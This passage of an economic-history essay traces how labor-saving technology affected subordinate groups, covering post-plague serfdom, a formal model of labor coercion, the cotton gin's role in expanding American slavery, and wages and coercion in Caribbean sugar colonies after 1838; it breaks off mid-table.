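# Labor-Saving Technology and Social Hierarchy, from the Cotton Gin to AI

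## Where a subordinate group's bargaining power comes from

Labor-saving technology is any tool or method that produces the same output with less human work, such as the cotton gin, the tractor or software that drafts letters and computer code. The people whose work it saved have often been near the bottom of a social order, as slaves, serfs, sharecroppers or members of low castes. Some gained better pay or the freedom to leave, some came under tighter control, and some were freed from their masters but lost their livelihoods at the same time. Explaining these different outcomes requires understanding why people of low rank ever get better terms from those above them. Economists and historians have debated this question most fully in the case of European serfdom after the Black Death, when plague changed what a peasant's work was worth.

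### The terms

A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups, reflected in their pay, freedom to leave, exposure to force, political voice and social standing. A subordinate group is one that ranks low because of its members' birth, race, caste, sex or legal status.

The serfs of eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, ranked low on all five measures. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how they owed their landlords unpaid labor and needed the landlord's consent to leave the estate or even to move to another village on it. Those who moved without consent risked fines, prison, forced service or reprisals against their relatives. After the nobility won a civil war, the crown and parliament had passed laws giving landlords these powers. Children inherited serfdom, and fewer than one in two hundred rural people were free.

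An event hardens a hierarchy if it makes it stricter on at least one of the five measures, and loosens it if it makes it weaker on at least one, so a single event can do both. Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom through their own assembly in 1816 and 1819. Former serfs could then move and buy land. But labor dues stayed legal until the middle of the century, the lords evicted many peasants, and living standards fell for decades, according to *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023). Abolition loosened the hierarchy on freedom to leave and hardened it on pay.

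Bargaining power is a group's ability to get better terms because its refusal would cost the other side something. Reapers have it when the wheat is ripe and lose it once the grain is in the barn. An outside option is the best life a worker could have by refusing or leaving an employer. For a serf, it might be an empty farm under another lord or a workshop in town. Coercion is force, law or threat that makes refusing or leaving worse. Denmark, for example, brought back serfdom in 1733 to limit the movement of farmhands. *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, by Jensen, Radu and colleagues, studies how this affected wages. A bottleneck task is the slowest step in production, and speeding it up raises demand for labor in the other steps. If four spinners can barely keep one weaver supplied with yarn, a faster spinning wheel creates work for weavers.

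### Scarce labor, east and west

Under serfdom a peasant held land from a lord, owed the lord labor or payments, and could not freely leave. Campop (2024), the Cambridge group for the history of population, explains that custom limited what lords could take in medieval western Europe, whereas Russian landlords had almost unlimited powers and could send serfs to work in industries off the estate and seize their earnings.

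The Black Death of 1346–53 left much of Europe with too few people to work the land. By 1500 almost all peasants in western Europe were free, while lords in Pomerania, Brandenburg, East Prussia and Poland were imposing serfdom on what had been one of the freest peasantries on the continent. Bosshart and Dittmar attribute both outcomes to the plague. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Return of Serfdom in the East* likewise describes eastern lords responding to the plague's labor shortages by taking away peasants' right to move.

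That version is probably too simple. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) uses ancient pollen to trace where farming shrank. The Max Planck Institute's *Black Death Mortality not as Widespread as Long Thought* reports that it shrank sharply in Scandinavia, France, southwestern Germany, Greece and central Italy, but continued without a break in much of central and eastern Europe. The Independent adds that labor-intensive cultivation even grew in parts of Poland and the Baltic countries. The first plague may have emptied less of the east than the textbook account implies. But eastern serfdom took about three centuries to build, and later wars, migrations and epidemics did leave eastern lords short of workers, so we still need to explain why scarce labor sometimes frees workers and sometimes binds them.

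The economist Evsey Domar argued that a scarcity of labor can lead to bondage. He made the argument in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published a year later as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Suppose good land is free and a family can raise a hundred bushels on a plot of its own. Nobody will work for an employer for less than a hundred bushels, and an employer who pays that much has nothing left. Landowners cannot live off rent either. Giving them legal title to all the land would help them little, because they would bid against one another for workers until wages again took the whole product. Abolishing the peasants' right to move ends this competition and lets landowners take everything above subsistence. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously."

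Russia was his main case. From the late fifteenth century the Muscovite state fought long wars and paid its cavalrymen in land, which was worth little without peasants. After 1552 the conquest of the Volga basin drew peasants away from the center. Magnates could lure those who remained with privileges and protection, so the lesser landholders pressed the state to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and had become serfs a hundred years later. As late as the nineteenth century, Russian novelists indicated a landowner's social rank by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned his acres.

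The historian M. M. Postan argued, by contrast, that a shortage of labor weakened serfdom. Lords with vacant farms had to compete for tenants, and a serf who disliked his terms could leave for better ones. On this view, English serfdom tightened in the crowded thirteenth century because peasants had nowhere else to go, and dissolved in the fifteenth, when the population was smaller. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after 1348. He turned to a political explanation, that landowners could not unite to restore serfdom because estates must have lost unequal shares of their peasants and the lords who had lost most would have welcomed runaways.

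*Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, a 1976 paper by the historian Robert Brenner, argues that politics alone determined whether scarce labor made peasants freer. It was as reasonable for lords to protect their incomes by taking freedom away as it was for peasants to use their scarcity to win it, so supply and demand can't explain which side prevailed. The lords won east of the river Elbe but lost in England and Catalonia. After 1349, English lords charged impossibly high fees for permission to move, legislated against high wages and in places raised rents, but by 1400 peasant revolt and flight had defeated them. In Catalonia, the lords' offensive looked likely to succeed until well after the middle of the fifteenth century, but peasant armies defeated it and won personal freedom in 1486.

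Brenner traced the different fates of peasants in western and eastern Germany to their villages. In the west, peasants had spent generations defending common pastures, fixing rents by charter and replacing the lord's headman with magistrates they elected. Eastern villages were younger and had been planned by landlords. Most had a single lord and no common land, and the lord's headman stayed in charge. Brenner did not accept that western towns had freed the serfs by taking them in, because few regions had even a tenth of their people in towns, guilds kept newcomers out of the trades, and the Catalan peasants won their freedom without significant help from the cities. He was equally doubtful that the grain trade explained eastern serfdom, since peasants in northwestern Germany grew grain for export and kept control of it while their northeastern neighbors were becoming serfs.

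The weakness of this kind of explanation is that class power is hard to observe except by looking at who won. Village charters and elected magistrates are useful evidence because they existed before the decisive fights. Mark Bailey's *Serfdom in medieval England* (2025) also helps, by arguing that English serfdom, which historians usually portray as highly oppressive, was weak when the plague struck. If Bailey is right, English lords had less power to defend serfdom than Brenner's account of a failed offensive suggests, and the peasants' victory needs less explanation.

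### A model of coercion

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put both effects of scarcity into a single model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). An employer meets a worker who owns nothing. The employer's project is worth V, the price of the product times the quantity, if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The employer buys an amount of coercion, g, and at the same time offers a contract with a wage for success and a punishment for failure. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call g "guns," but the term also covers guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts, political connections and strikebreakers.

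The worker then accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses suffers g and escapes to the outside option u, for a total of u − g. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, a, which is the probability that the project succeeds, and each extra unit of effort is harder on the worker than the last. Because the employer can punish as well as pay, the employer can always make staying exactly as good as refusing. The worker's welfare is therefore exactly u − g, even though the employer never needs to use the guns on a worker who stays.

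A worked example makes the results easier to see. Let effort cost the worker a² and coercion cost the employer g². A little more effort then costs the worker 2a, so to get effort a the employer must make success better than failure by that amount. The contract as a whole must also be worth u − g to the worker. Together these two conditions fix the wage after a success at 2a − a² + u − g. The employer pays it with probability a and pays nothing after a failure, which gives

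profit = a(V − u + g) − 2a² + a³ − g².

One more unit of coercion, g, lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only when the project succeeds, so this saves a on average, where a is both the worker's effort and the probability of success. The extra unit costs 2g, so the employer's best choice is g = a/2. An employer who wants hard work has to pay the wage often, and so has the most to gain from a worker who is afraid to refuse. Substituting g = a/2 into the profit formula shows that the most profitable effort solves V − u = 3.5a − 3a², where V is what the worker's success is worth to the employer and u is what the worker could have elsewhere. For a given cost of coercion, effort and coercion therefore depend only on V − u.

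(Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume effort costs that climb without limit as success becomes certain. A plain square does not, but the employer's best choice still falls well inside the possible range, and the comparisons go the way their propositions predict.)

| Case | V | u | Effort a | Coercion g | Wage after success | Worker's welfare u − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
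| Success worth more | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Success worth less | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Better outside option | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.183 | 0.091 | 0.33 | −0.0015 |
| Coercion twice as costly | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.045 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| Success worth less, outside option gone | 0.37 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.16 | −0.059 |

When V rises from 0.63 to 0.83, the worker earns more after a success but is worse off overall. The employer wants more effort and uses 50% more coercion to get it, and the added threat hurts the worker more than the higher wage helps. When V instead falls to 0.37, coercion halves and the worker gains. A more productive employer therefore makes the worker worse off here, whereas it would help the worker in an ordinary labor market. The same reasoning explains how coerced workers can earn nearly as much as comparable free workers and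 still have miserable lives.

In the model, raising the worker's outside option, u, by 0.04 increases the worker's welfare by almost 0.05, because the employer also uses less coercion. Workers with better alternatives are harder to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, pays the wage less often, and gains less from each unit of coercion.

Brenner's village charters belong in the row where coercion becomes twice as costly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take the cost of coercion as given and say it depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology. In the example, doubling that cost cuts coercion by more than half and helps the worker slightly more than the better outside option did. The model does not explain how peasants bring about such a change. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how employers get the state to help them. The model covers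 pay, force and the chance to leave, so political voice and social standing enter only through the cost of coercion, if at all.

A plague raises both V and u. With fewer workers, the lord's grain becomes scarcer and more expensive, which raises V and favors more coercion, as Domar thought. Wages in towns and on free farms also rise, which raises u and favors less coercion, as Postan thought. The outcome depends on which rises more. In the west, towns and vacant farms probably raised u a lot. In the east, there were few towns, and western Europe was buying eastern grain, which would have raised V further. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's earlier working paper (2009), which discusses this more fully, gives the most weight to that western demand.

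The value of leaving, u, also depends on how other employers behave. A runaway may end up with another coercive lord, and the more likely that is, the more other lords' coercion lowers u. If the chance is one in two, u falls by the full average level of coercion in the economy. Landlords who return one another's runaways therefore worsen the terms even of serfs who never think of leaving.

In *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (2018), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared 11,670 Bohemian serf villages in 1757, all under much the same law, so that differences in political institutions could not distort the results. They found that villages with more land per household, where labor was scarcer, owed more forced labor. For most villages, 10 percent more land per household went with 2 to 3.5 percent more forced labor by people alone, and 5 to 10 percent more where serfs had to bring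 draft animals. The pattern weakened where labor was extremely scarce, because serfs there needed nearly all their working time to stay alive. Nearby towns did not measurably reduce forced labor. Only 3 or 4 percent of people in the Habsburg lands, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 17 to 19 percent in European societies without serfdom, and the towns used their privileges to suppress competing rural crafts.

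Raster's evidence from Estonia comes closer to an experiment. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but its severity varied widely between neighboring manors, for no reason that Raster could find in their soil, roads, density or earlier labor dues. Written contracts record what each household owed before and after. On a manor whose population halved, the lord demanded about four more days of labor a week for each *haken* of land (roughly six hectares), compared with an average of about 27. A household usually held half a haken or less, and several people shared the work. A second method, based directly on recorded deaths, puts the increase at about nine days, with a wide margin of error. The two earlier plagues had much smaller effects. Estonian serfs had few places to go, since the German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and sent runaways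 back.

Both studies support Domar, but only where the law already ties peasants to the land, which was his own condition. The English and Catalan cases remain better evidence of what labor scarcity does where workers can leave.

### What a machine changes

Domar noticed that technology could make forced labor either more or less profitable. He thought the cotton gin had greatly increased the profitability of slavery. A switch from crops to sheep, which need much land and few people, might have made serfdom less profitable in medieval England by creating a surplus of workers. He considered this as an explanation for why serfdom did not return after the plague, but dropped the idea when he found that legal English wool exports had fallen by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

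In the model, a machine that speeds up a bottleneck task raises V for everyone who works on the other steps, as the cotton gin did for field workers. If those workers cannot leave, their employer has reason to drive and guard them harder. A machine that does the workers' own task lowers V, as the mechanical cotton picker eventually did. This is the case in the table where success is worth less, and that change alone makes the worker better off.

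But usually more than one employer adopts a machine. When every farm in a district buys the same one, neighboring farms no longer need the workers either, so the outside option u falls along with V. In the last row of the table, V drops to 0.37 as before, and u drops from 0.05 to zero. Coercion falls from 0.10 to 0.059, so an observer counting guards and runaway notices would report progress. Yet the wage after a success has halved, successes are less frequent, and the worker's payoff has fallen from −0.05 to −0.059.

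The plague at least made peasants more valuable in both halves of Europe, which gave lords reason to hold them or to pay them. A machine that replaces workers can remove both reasons at once. Domar described a similar outcome without any machine. He argued that if population keeps growing in a poor society, a free worker eventually costs little more than a slave's keep. Owning people then becomes pointless, and the slaves become "free provided they stay poor."

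The model gives the same result at its limit. Once V is no higher than u, the employer does best by neither hiring nor threatening anyone. The worker is then free to leave and gets u, which depends on whether there is land to farm, work in another trade or district, or public relief.

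## The cotton gin and the growth of slavery, 1793–1860

The cotton gin was Domar's example of a machine that made forced labor more profitable. A gin separates cotton fiber, or lint, from the seeds. Eli Whitney built a new kind of gin on a Georgia plantation in 1793. It saved a great deal of work in that one step of production, and slavery expanded with the cotton crop over the next seven decades. Just before the Civil War, nearly 4 million people were enslaved in the United States. The economic historian Jenny Bourne puts their market value at $3.1 to $3.6 billion.

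### Cleaning cotton by hand, by roller and by Whitney's gin

American planters grew two species of cotton. Sea Island cotton had long fibers and smooth seeds that were easy to remove, but it grew only near the coast. Upland, or short-staple, cotton grew inland, and its lint clung to fuzzy green seeds. According to the history site History Moments (2020), cleaning one pound of upland lint by hand was a day's work for a woman. Enslaved men, women and children usually did it in the evening, after a day in the fields, sitting in circles with one person assigned to wake those who dozed. According to an engineering series from the University of Houston, a 500-pound bale holds about five million seeds, or ten thousand per pound. At that rate, a woman who cleaned a pound in ten hours removed a seed every three or four seconds.

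People also cleaned cotton with machines before Whitney's gin. The historian Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), quoted at length in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, traces gins back to at least the fifth century. These older gins used rollers to pinch the lint and pull it off the seed. By the 1780s American planters had foot-powered roller gins, "barrel" gins powered by animals or water, and a self-feeding gin by Joseph Eve that needed almost no skill to run. Whitney estimated that a foot ginner averaged 25 pounds a day. Foot ginners were skilled, and Lakwete calls them the most valuable men a planter owned or hired.

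Whitney replaced the rollers with a cylinder of wire teeth, which pulled the lint through a metal grate too narrow for the seeds. The first machine he put to work was at most a third of the size he thought practical, and one man turned it. In a letter that History Moments reprints, he reported that the daily task was fifty pounds of clean upland cotton. That September Whitney told his father that one man could clean ten times as much as before, that a man and a horse could do the work of fifty men, and that the machine did this "without throwing any class of People out of business." By 1812, when he was asking Congress to renew his patent, he had raised the figure from fifty men to a thousand. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in past technologies, judges some of his figures too high and estimates that the gin equaled ten to twenty-five years of progress at the earlier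 rate.

The new gin damaged the fiber, and textile makers complained for years. Planters bought or copied it anyway, and by 1800 almost every plantation in Mississippi had one. Whitney and his partner had hoped to keep control of the machines and gin other people's crops for two-fifths of the profit, paid in cotton. But planters built their own versions, and a flaw in the patent law defeated the partners' lawsuits until 1800, according to the US National Archives' DocsTeach page *Eli Whitney's Request to Renew his Cotton Gin Patent*. Most of the gain therefore went to the people who already owned the land and the enslaved workers.

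### Days of cleaning for each worker's crop

The gin's effect depended on how much cotton one person could grow. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) divides the crop by the number of enslaved farm workers aged ten or over in the cotton counties, which gives 1.04 bales of 400 pounds per worker in 1800, or 416 pounds of lint, and 4.26 bales in 1860. The 1800 figure is rough, since many of these workers grew other crops and free farmers grew some of the cotton. Dividing the 416 pounds by the cleaning rates gives the following.

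| Year | Lint per enslaved worker | Days to clean by hand (1 lb a day) | Days with a foot gin (25 lb a day) | Days with Whitney's hand-turned gin (50 lb a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 416 lb | 416 | 17 | 8 |
| 1830 | 856 lb | 856 | 34 | 17 |
| 1860 | 1,704 lb | 1,704 | 68 | 34 |

(Horse- and water-driven gins cut the last column further.)

A plantation that cleaned only by hand could not have cleaned even the 1800 crop within the year. In 1811 an average picker brought in about 40 pounds of unginned cotton a day, which held about 13 pounds of lint, since the seeds weigh twice as much as the lint. One day's picking took thirteen days to clean by hand, but only a quarter of a day with Whitney's gin. Once the gin removed this bottleneck, the size of the crop depended on how much people could plant, hoe and pick, and every early attempt to build a mechanical harvester failed.

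By the same figures, the gin sharply raised the value of a field hand's labor to an owner. Whitney told Congress that cleaned green-seed cotton had once been worth less than the cost of cleaning it, and he valued a day's labor at 20 cents. Suppose the lint sold for 18 cents a pound, a price low enough to fit his statement. One worker's yearly crop of 416 pounds would then sell for about $75. Cleaning it by hand would cost $83, so the planter would lose money even before counting the cost of growing it. Cleaning it with Whitney's gin would cost $1.66, leaving the owner about $73 a year before the costs of food, land and supervision.

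But with a foot gin the cleaning costs $3.33 and leaves almost $72. The importance of Whitney's gin therefore depends on whether inland planters could already clean short-staple cotton with roller gins. The National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* describes his machine as the first to clean short-staple cotton. Lakwete writes instead that most planters used foot gins for both short- and long-staple cotton. American cotton output was already rising fast between 1790 and 1793, and AI Impacts finds that it followed much the same path afterwards. Whitney also had an interest in making the old methods look hopeless. But planters would hardly have rushed to copy a machine that damaged their lint if their old gins had worked well. Foot gins had probably eased the cleaning bottleneck for planters who could get skilled ginners, and Whitney's gin eased it for the rest.

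### Growth and forced migration

Cotton output grew by 6.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1860, about sixtyfold in all. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode 2008) compares this with the growth of slavery. From 1804 the enslaved population grew by 2.4 percent a year, doubling about every 29 years, although Congress outlawed the import of slaves in 1807. The price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9 percent a year after inflation, and so nearly tripled. Buyers paid these rising prices even though cotton became slightly cheaper, which made sense only because each enslaved worker was producing much more of it.

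Most of the growth was in what Olmstead and Rhode call the New South: Alabama, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Tennessee and Texas. Their Old South is Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia and Florida. The last column comes from Masera and Rosenberg's *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think* (2020).

| Year | Bales per enslaved worker, Old South | Bales per enslaved worker, New South | New South's share of enslaved farm workers | New South's share of cotton | Enslaved share of the Southern population |
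|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1.15 | 2.17 | 4% | 8% | 33.9% |
| 1820 | 1.25 | 2.40 | 23% | 37% | 34.3% |
| 1830 | 1.66 | 3.14 | 32% | 47% | 34.7% |
| 1840 | 1.95 | 4.02 | 48% | 65% | 34.2% |
| 1850 | 2.65 | 3.89 | 56% | 65% | 33.4% |
| 1860 | 2.56 | 5.36 | 61% | 76% | 32.3% |

The settled area of the South tripled over these fifty years, but about a third of its people were enslaved at every census. Owners took slavery west as fast as free settlers moved there.

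A worker in the New South produced about twice as much cotton as one in the Old South, so an owner in Virginia could profit by moving enslaved people west or selling them to someone who would. Masera and Rosenberg estimate that shifts in where cotton was most profitable account for the relocation of 800,000 enslaved people between 1810 and 1860. At most 70 percent of them moved with their owners, and the rest, at least 240,000 people, were presumably sold through the domestic slave trade. Olmstead and Rhode note that ties to family and place counted for far less in these moves than in free people's decisions about whether to migrate. Women picked almost as much cotton as men, so owners sent both west, whereas men heavily outnumbered women on the free frontier of the Northwest. Owners could also borrow against the people they held to buy the best western land.

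The spread of cotton widened the gap between enslaved and free people in their exposure to force, even for enslaved people who never saw a cotton field. An enslaved family on a Maryland or Virginia farm now lived under the threat that its owner might sell a parent or child to a trader bound for the Deep South.

### Mills, land and seed

The gin was one of several causes of slavery's growth. British inventors had mechanized spinning in the decades before 1793, and without their mills there would have been no market for so much cotton. The Liverpool firm of Peel, Yates & Co. imported its first seven bales in November 1785, according to The American Yawp's *The Cotton Revolution*, a chapter of an open history textbook. By 1860 the American crop had reached two billion pounds, and cotton made up more than 60 percent of the country's exports, according to CCCOnline's *The Rise of "King" Cotton*.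 The United States took the land from the Creek, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Cherokee and other Native nations through war, treaties made under pressure and, in the 1830s, forced removal.

Better seed also increased cotton production. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought back cotton seed from Mexico City. Planters in the Mississippi Valley crossed it with local cotton and selected the best plants over many generations. The new varieties yielded more, resisted disease better and were much easier to pick. Olmstead and Rhode measured the effect using surviving records of 142 plantations, which list 704,800 daily weighings of cotton picked by 6,200 enslaved people. The average amount one person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862.

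Regional differences in picking rates point to better seed as a cause of the increase, though weights alone can't rule out that owners drove people harder. In 1811 pickers in the New South brought in only 9 percent more than those in the Old South. By 1840, when the western varieties had spread in the west but lagged in the southeast, the gap was 81 percent. By 1861 it had narrowed to 51 percent. Owners in Georgia had the same powers of punishment as those in Mississippi, so differences in force are unlikely to explain a gap that opened and then partly closed. Better seed and harsher driving could also have worked together, since a plant that was easier to pick increased what an owner gained from each extra hour of forced work.

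Olmstead and Rhode also calculated the sources of growth in cotton output between 1840 and 1860. Higher output per worker within each county would have produced 21 percent of the increase if the 1840 workforce had stayed where it was. A larger workforce would have produced 30 percent if output per worker had stayed at its 1840 level. The remaining 49 percent came from the movement of people to better cotton counties, combined with the other two changes. Almost half of the growth therefore depended on moving people west against their will, or at least on getting labor there some other way.

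The gin cannot be credited directly with any of these later gains, because it spread within a few years and output per worker quadrupled after that. But the gains depended on it, since by 1861 a picker in the New South gathered 126 pounds a day, which made 42 pounds of lint, and cleaning that by hand would have taken six weeks. Some upland plants had smooth black seeds that did not require a saw gin, so breeders could have offered one way around the problem. But in one test, plants grown from such seed yielded 28 percent lint, against 40 percent for fuzzy seed, so a planter who chose them would have lost three-tenths of the crop.

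### Manumission and the defense of slavery

In 1782 Virginia's legislature let owners free people by deed or will, and many did. Southern states later tightened their laws on manumission, the freeing of a slave by the owner. Georgia began requiring an act of the legislature for manumission in 1801, and South Carolina did the same in 1820. Virginia began requiring newly freed people to leave the state within a year in 1806, and Louisiana banned manumission outright in 1857. Cotton was only part of the reason. Virginia grew little of it, and its lawmakers were reacting in part to Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith who had planned an uprising near Richmond in 1800. Still, as slave prices rose, freeing someone in Virginia meant giving up a larger payment from a trader.

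The defense of slavery changed too. Many slaveholders of the Revolutionary generation had called it an evil that they could not safely end, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good." In 1858 a Mississippi newspaper described a free Black person as "an anomaly" and a contradiction of the Bible.

Masera and Rosenberg tested county by county whether cotton profits caused this change in politics. They first used soil and climate to work out how much cotton and how much wheat each county could grow, a ratio that never changes. But every time settlers opened better cotton land farther west, the older counties fell in the ranking. Masera and Rosenberg measured each county's fall by the area of settled Southern land that suited cotton better. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for regional trends and distance from the North.

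Between 1810 and 1860, a typical county fell behind in cotton by about a million square kilometers. This lowered the enslaved share of its population by 11 to 15 percentage points. Its representatives in Congress became about 15 points less likely to vote for slavery, compared with an average of 72 percent. The number of free Black residents rose by about 30 percent. A count of slavery-related words in 90,000 issues of 282 newspapers showed that where cotton was losing its advantage, pro-slavery papers wrote much less about slavery and other papers wrote more.

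The departure of slaveholders explains only about 30 percent of the change in voting. The rest must come from people who stayed, and three-quarters of Southern white men owned no slaves. Rosenberg's *Identity Politics* attributes non-slaveholders' support for slavery to patronage. White laborers earned more in plantation counties, where planters offered them wages and security in return for loyalty. Planters also influenced the local press. When the planters moved west, wages and newspapers changed, and support for slavery fell.

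The study has two limits. First, a county could only fall in the ranking, because new settlement could add better cotton land but not remove it. The results therefore measure the effect of the gin, which made cotton profitable, only if support rises with profits as readily as it falls with them. That assumption is plausible, but the study's design cannot test it. Second, the ranking explains less than a thousandth of the remaining variation in individual votes in Congress, so although it shifted the average, it is a poor predictor of how a given congressman would vote.

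### Could free farmers have grown the cotton?

The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that growing cotton did not require slavery. Unlike sugar, which required expensive mills and large estates, cotton needed little equipment and grew efficiently on a farm of any size. In the *Tawney Lecture 2019* (2020), he calls slavery "a 'pre-existing condition'" and argues that planters put enslaved people to work on cotton because they already owned them and needed to replace declining crops such as tobacco and indigo. In *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, an article for Behavioral Scientist, he suggests that if the new Constitution had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have settled the cotton country much as they settled Ohio and Indiana.

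Some evidence suggests that cotton could have expanded without slavery. Small farmers took up the crop first in the Southeast in the 1790s, and larger slaveholders followed gradually. Free farmers grew only 5 to 10 percent of the crop by the 1850s, but after the Civil War white farmers in the Piedmont, the hill country east of the Appalachians, became the largest source of new cotton. By the 1880s the price of cotton in Liverpool had returned to its prewar level. Wright adds that slavery may even have held the crop back, because the South recruited few free migrants and neglected roads and railways.

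The historian Joe Francis objects that free people could have earned more by growing other crops. In *Cotton and Slavery in Antebellum America*, Francis (2022) uses estimates of farm labor from 1840–60 to show that earning $100 took 626 hours in cotton but only 268 in wheat. The price of American cotton would have had to double, to about 22 cents a pound, to attract free workers, and Brazil's slave plantations would probably have taken the British market. Francis considers the postwar expansion of cotton weak evidence against this, because the white farmers who grew more of it relied on low-paid Black workers.

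Francis's figures for labor hours are a problem for Wright's argument, but they don't settle the matter. On these figures, an acre of cotton took 133 hours and earned about $21, while an acre of wheat took 24 hours and earned about $9. A family with little cleared land and a full year of labor to use might well have chosen cotton. Wheat also did poorly in much of the Deep South, though a free family could have moved to where it grew well. In *Was Free Soil Magic Dirt?*, Bleakley and Rhode (2023) use soil and climate data to find that free-soil farming could have prospered in the Upper South, but its prospects in the main cotton states are uncertain. Abolition in 1790 would most likely have led to a smaller and more expensive cotton crop, grown largely by families.

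The cotton gin could cause slavery to grow only in a country that already allowed it. If slavery had been illegal, the gin would still have made work in the cotton fields more valuable, but the farmers would have kept the gain.

### How saving labor raised the demand for slaves

The gin mechanized cleaning, but people still planted, hoed and picked cotton by hand. Cheaper cleaning lowered the cost of a pound of lint, and British mills bought so much more that planters needed more additional field labor than the gin had saved. If the mills had wanted only a fixed amount, faster cleaning would have left planters with more workers than they needed. Demand did have limits, and a study that Olmstead and Rhode cite estimated that each 10 percent increase in cotton land lowered the price of slaves by 1.3 to 1.9 percent. But for most of the period demand grew faster than the South could add workers.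 After 1807 planters could not legally import more people from Africa, so they bid against one another for those already enslaved in the country, and the price of every enslaved person rose.

In a free labor market such bidding raises wages, but under slavery it raised the price that one owner paid another for enslaved people and, as the model of coercion predicts, gave owners more reason to use force. *Eli Whitney's Cotton Gin Patent Drawing*, a National Archives teaching resource on DocsTeach, describes the result as larger plantations with work that was "more regimented and relentless."

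Wright's point that cotton could grow on a farm of any size also helps explain why planters held on to slavery so firmly. Cheap land lay to the west, and a free man with a hoe, some seed and the use of a neighbor's gin could grow cotton there for himself. Planters therefore faced Domar's problem of free land and, like the Russian landholders, relied on laws that kept workers from leaving. The gin made cotton profitable, and because it was cheap and easy to copy, it would have served a free Black farmer in Mississippi as well as it served the planter.

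## Control of plantation workers after emancipation, 1838–1930

Emancipation gave plantation workers the right to refuse work, but in most places no land. Planters tried to deter refusal through evictions, debts, taxes and jail. Britain ended slavery in its Caribbean sugar colonies in 1838, a generation before the United States, and by 1913 the price of sugar had fallen by three-quarters. The colonies are therefore an unusually clear test of whether a group gains or loses when its labor becomes less valuable to its employers.

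### Fourteen sugar colonies

After plantation workers became free on August 1, 1838, half or more had left the plantations by early fall in many colonies, and wages rose sharply. Many workers had to return by spring because they could find no other work, and by 1848 wages had lost all their gains. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015) attribute the fall to what they call legal coercion, the planters' use of colonial legislatures, courts and police to stop freed people from earning a living elsewhere.

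Freed people regarded their cottages and garden plots as their own, but the courts treated this housing and land as payment for a full year's labor. That labor included weeks of about 90 hours at the sugar harvest, when the workers' own crops were also ripe. If a worker left mid-season, the planter could take the cottage and destroy the crops. Governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots, and the Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad. A smallholder with five acres could pay more tax than a planter with 500, according to *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2016), another draft of the same study. Magistrates, many of them former overseers, jailed people for setting foot on abandoned estates. Some colonies also paid to bring in indentured workers from India, and Dippel and colleagues estimate that this lowered wages by about a fifth in Guyana, which received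 the most of these workers.

In the terms of the coercion model, planters were mainly lowering workers' outside option. Sugar prices were also falling as growers elsewhere planted more cane and European farmers made sugar from beets. The falling price made cane workers' labor worth less to employers, as a machine that replaced them would have done. In an ordinary labor market, wages should have fallen with the price, but across the 14 colonies as a whole, wages and sugar prices were unrelated.

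To find out why, Dippel and colleagues used the Colonial Blue Books, the yearly returns that each colony sent to London, to collect data on daily farm wages, exports and the number of people jailed from 1838 to 1913. They measured the planters' power by sugar's share of a colony's exports. Every colony started out almost wholly dependent on sugar, and geography explains most of the later differences. Barbados is low and flat, and on the eve of emancipation plantations owned over 95 percent of it. In mountainous St. Vincent, 70 percent of the land was still public, according to VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*. Its interior was unsuited to cane but could grow food and cocoa, and freed people settled there with or without permission. The Virgin Islands lost their sugar industry after hurricanes struck in 1848, 1852, 1867 and 1871, because sugar was so cheap that the planters did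 not rebuild their mills.

The wage estimate has two main parts:

log wage = 0.19 × log sugar price − 0.44 × sugar's share of exports + a constant for each colony.

The first part is the ordinary effect of demand for labor, and the second is the effect of planter power. The estimated changes between 1838 and 1913, converted from logarithms to percentages, are as follows. Jamaica fell between the second and third groups.

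| Colonies | Effect of cheaper sugar on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Net change in wages | Change in jailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar stayed dominant (Antigua, Barbados, Guyana, St. Kitts, Nevis) | −21% | 0 | −21% | 0 |
| Sugar fell to under half of exports (St. Lucia, Trinidad, Tobago) | −21% | +27% | 0 | −29% |
| Sugar disappeared (Virgin Islands, Grenada, Dominica, St. Vincent, Montserrat) | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

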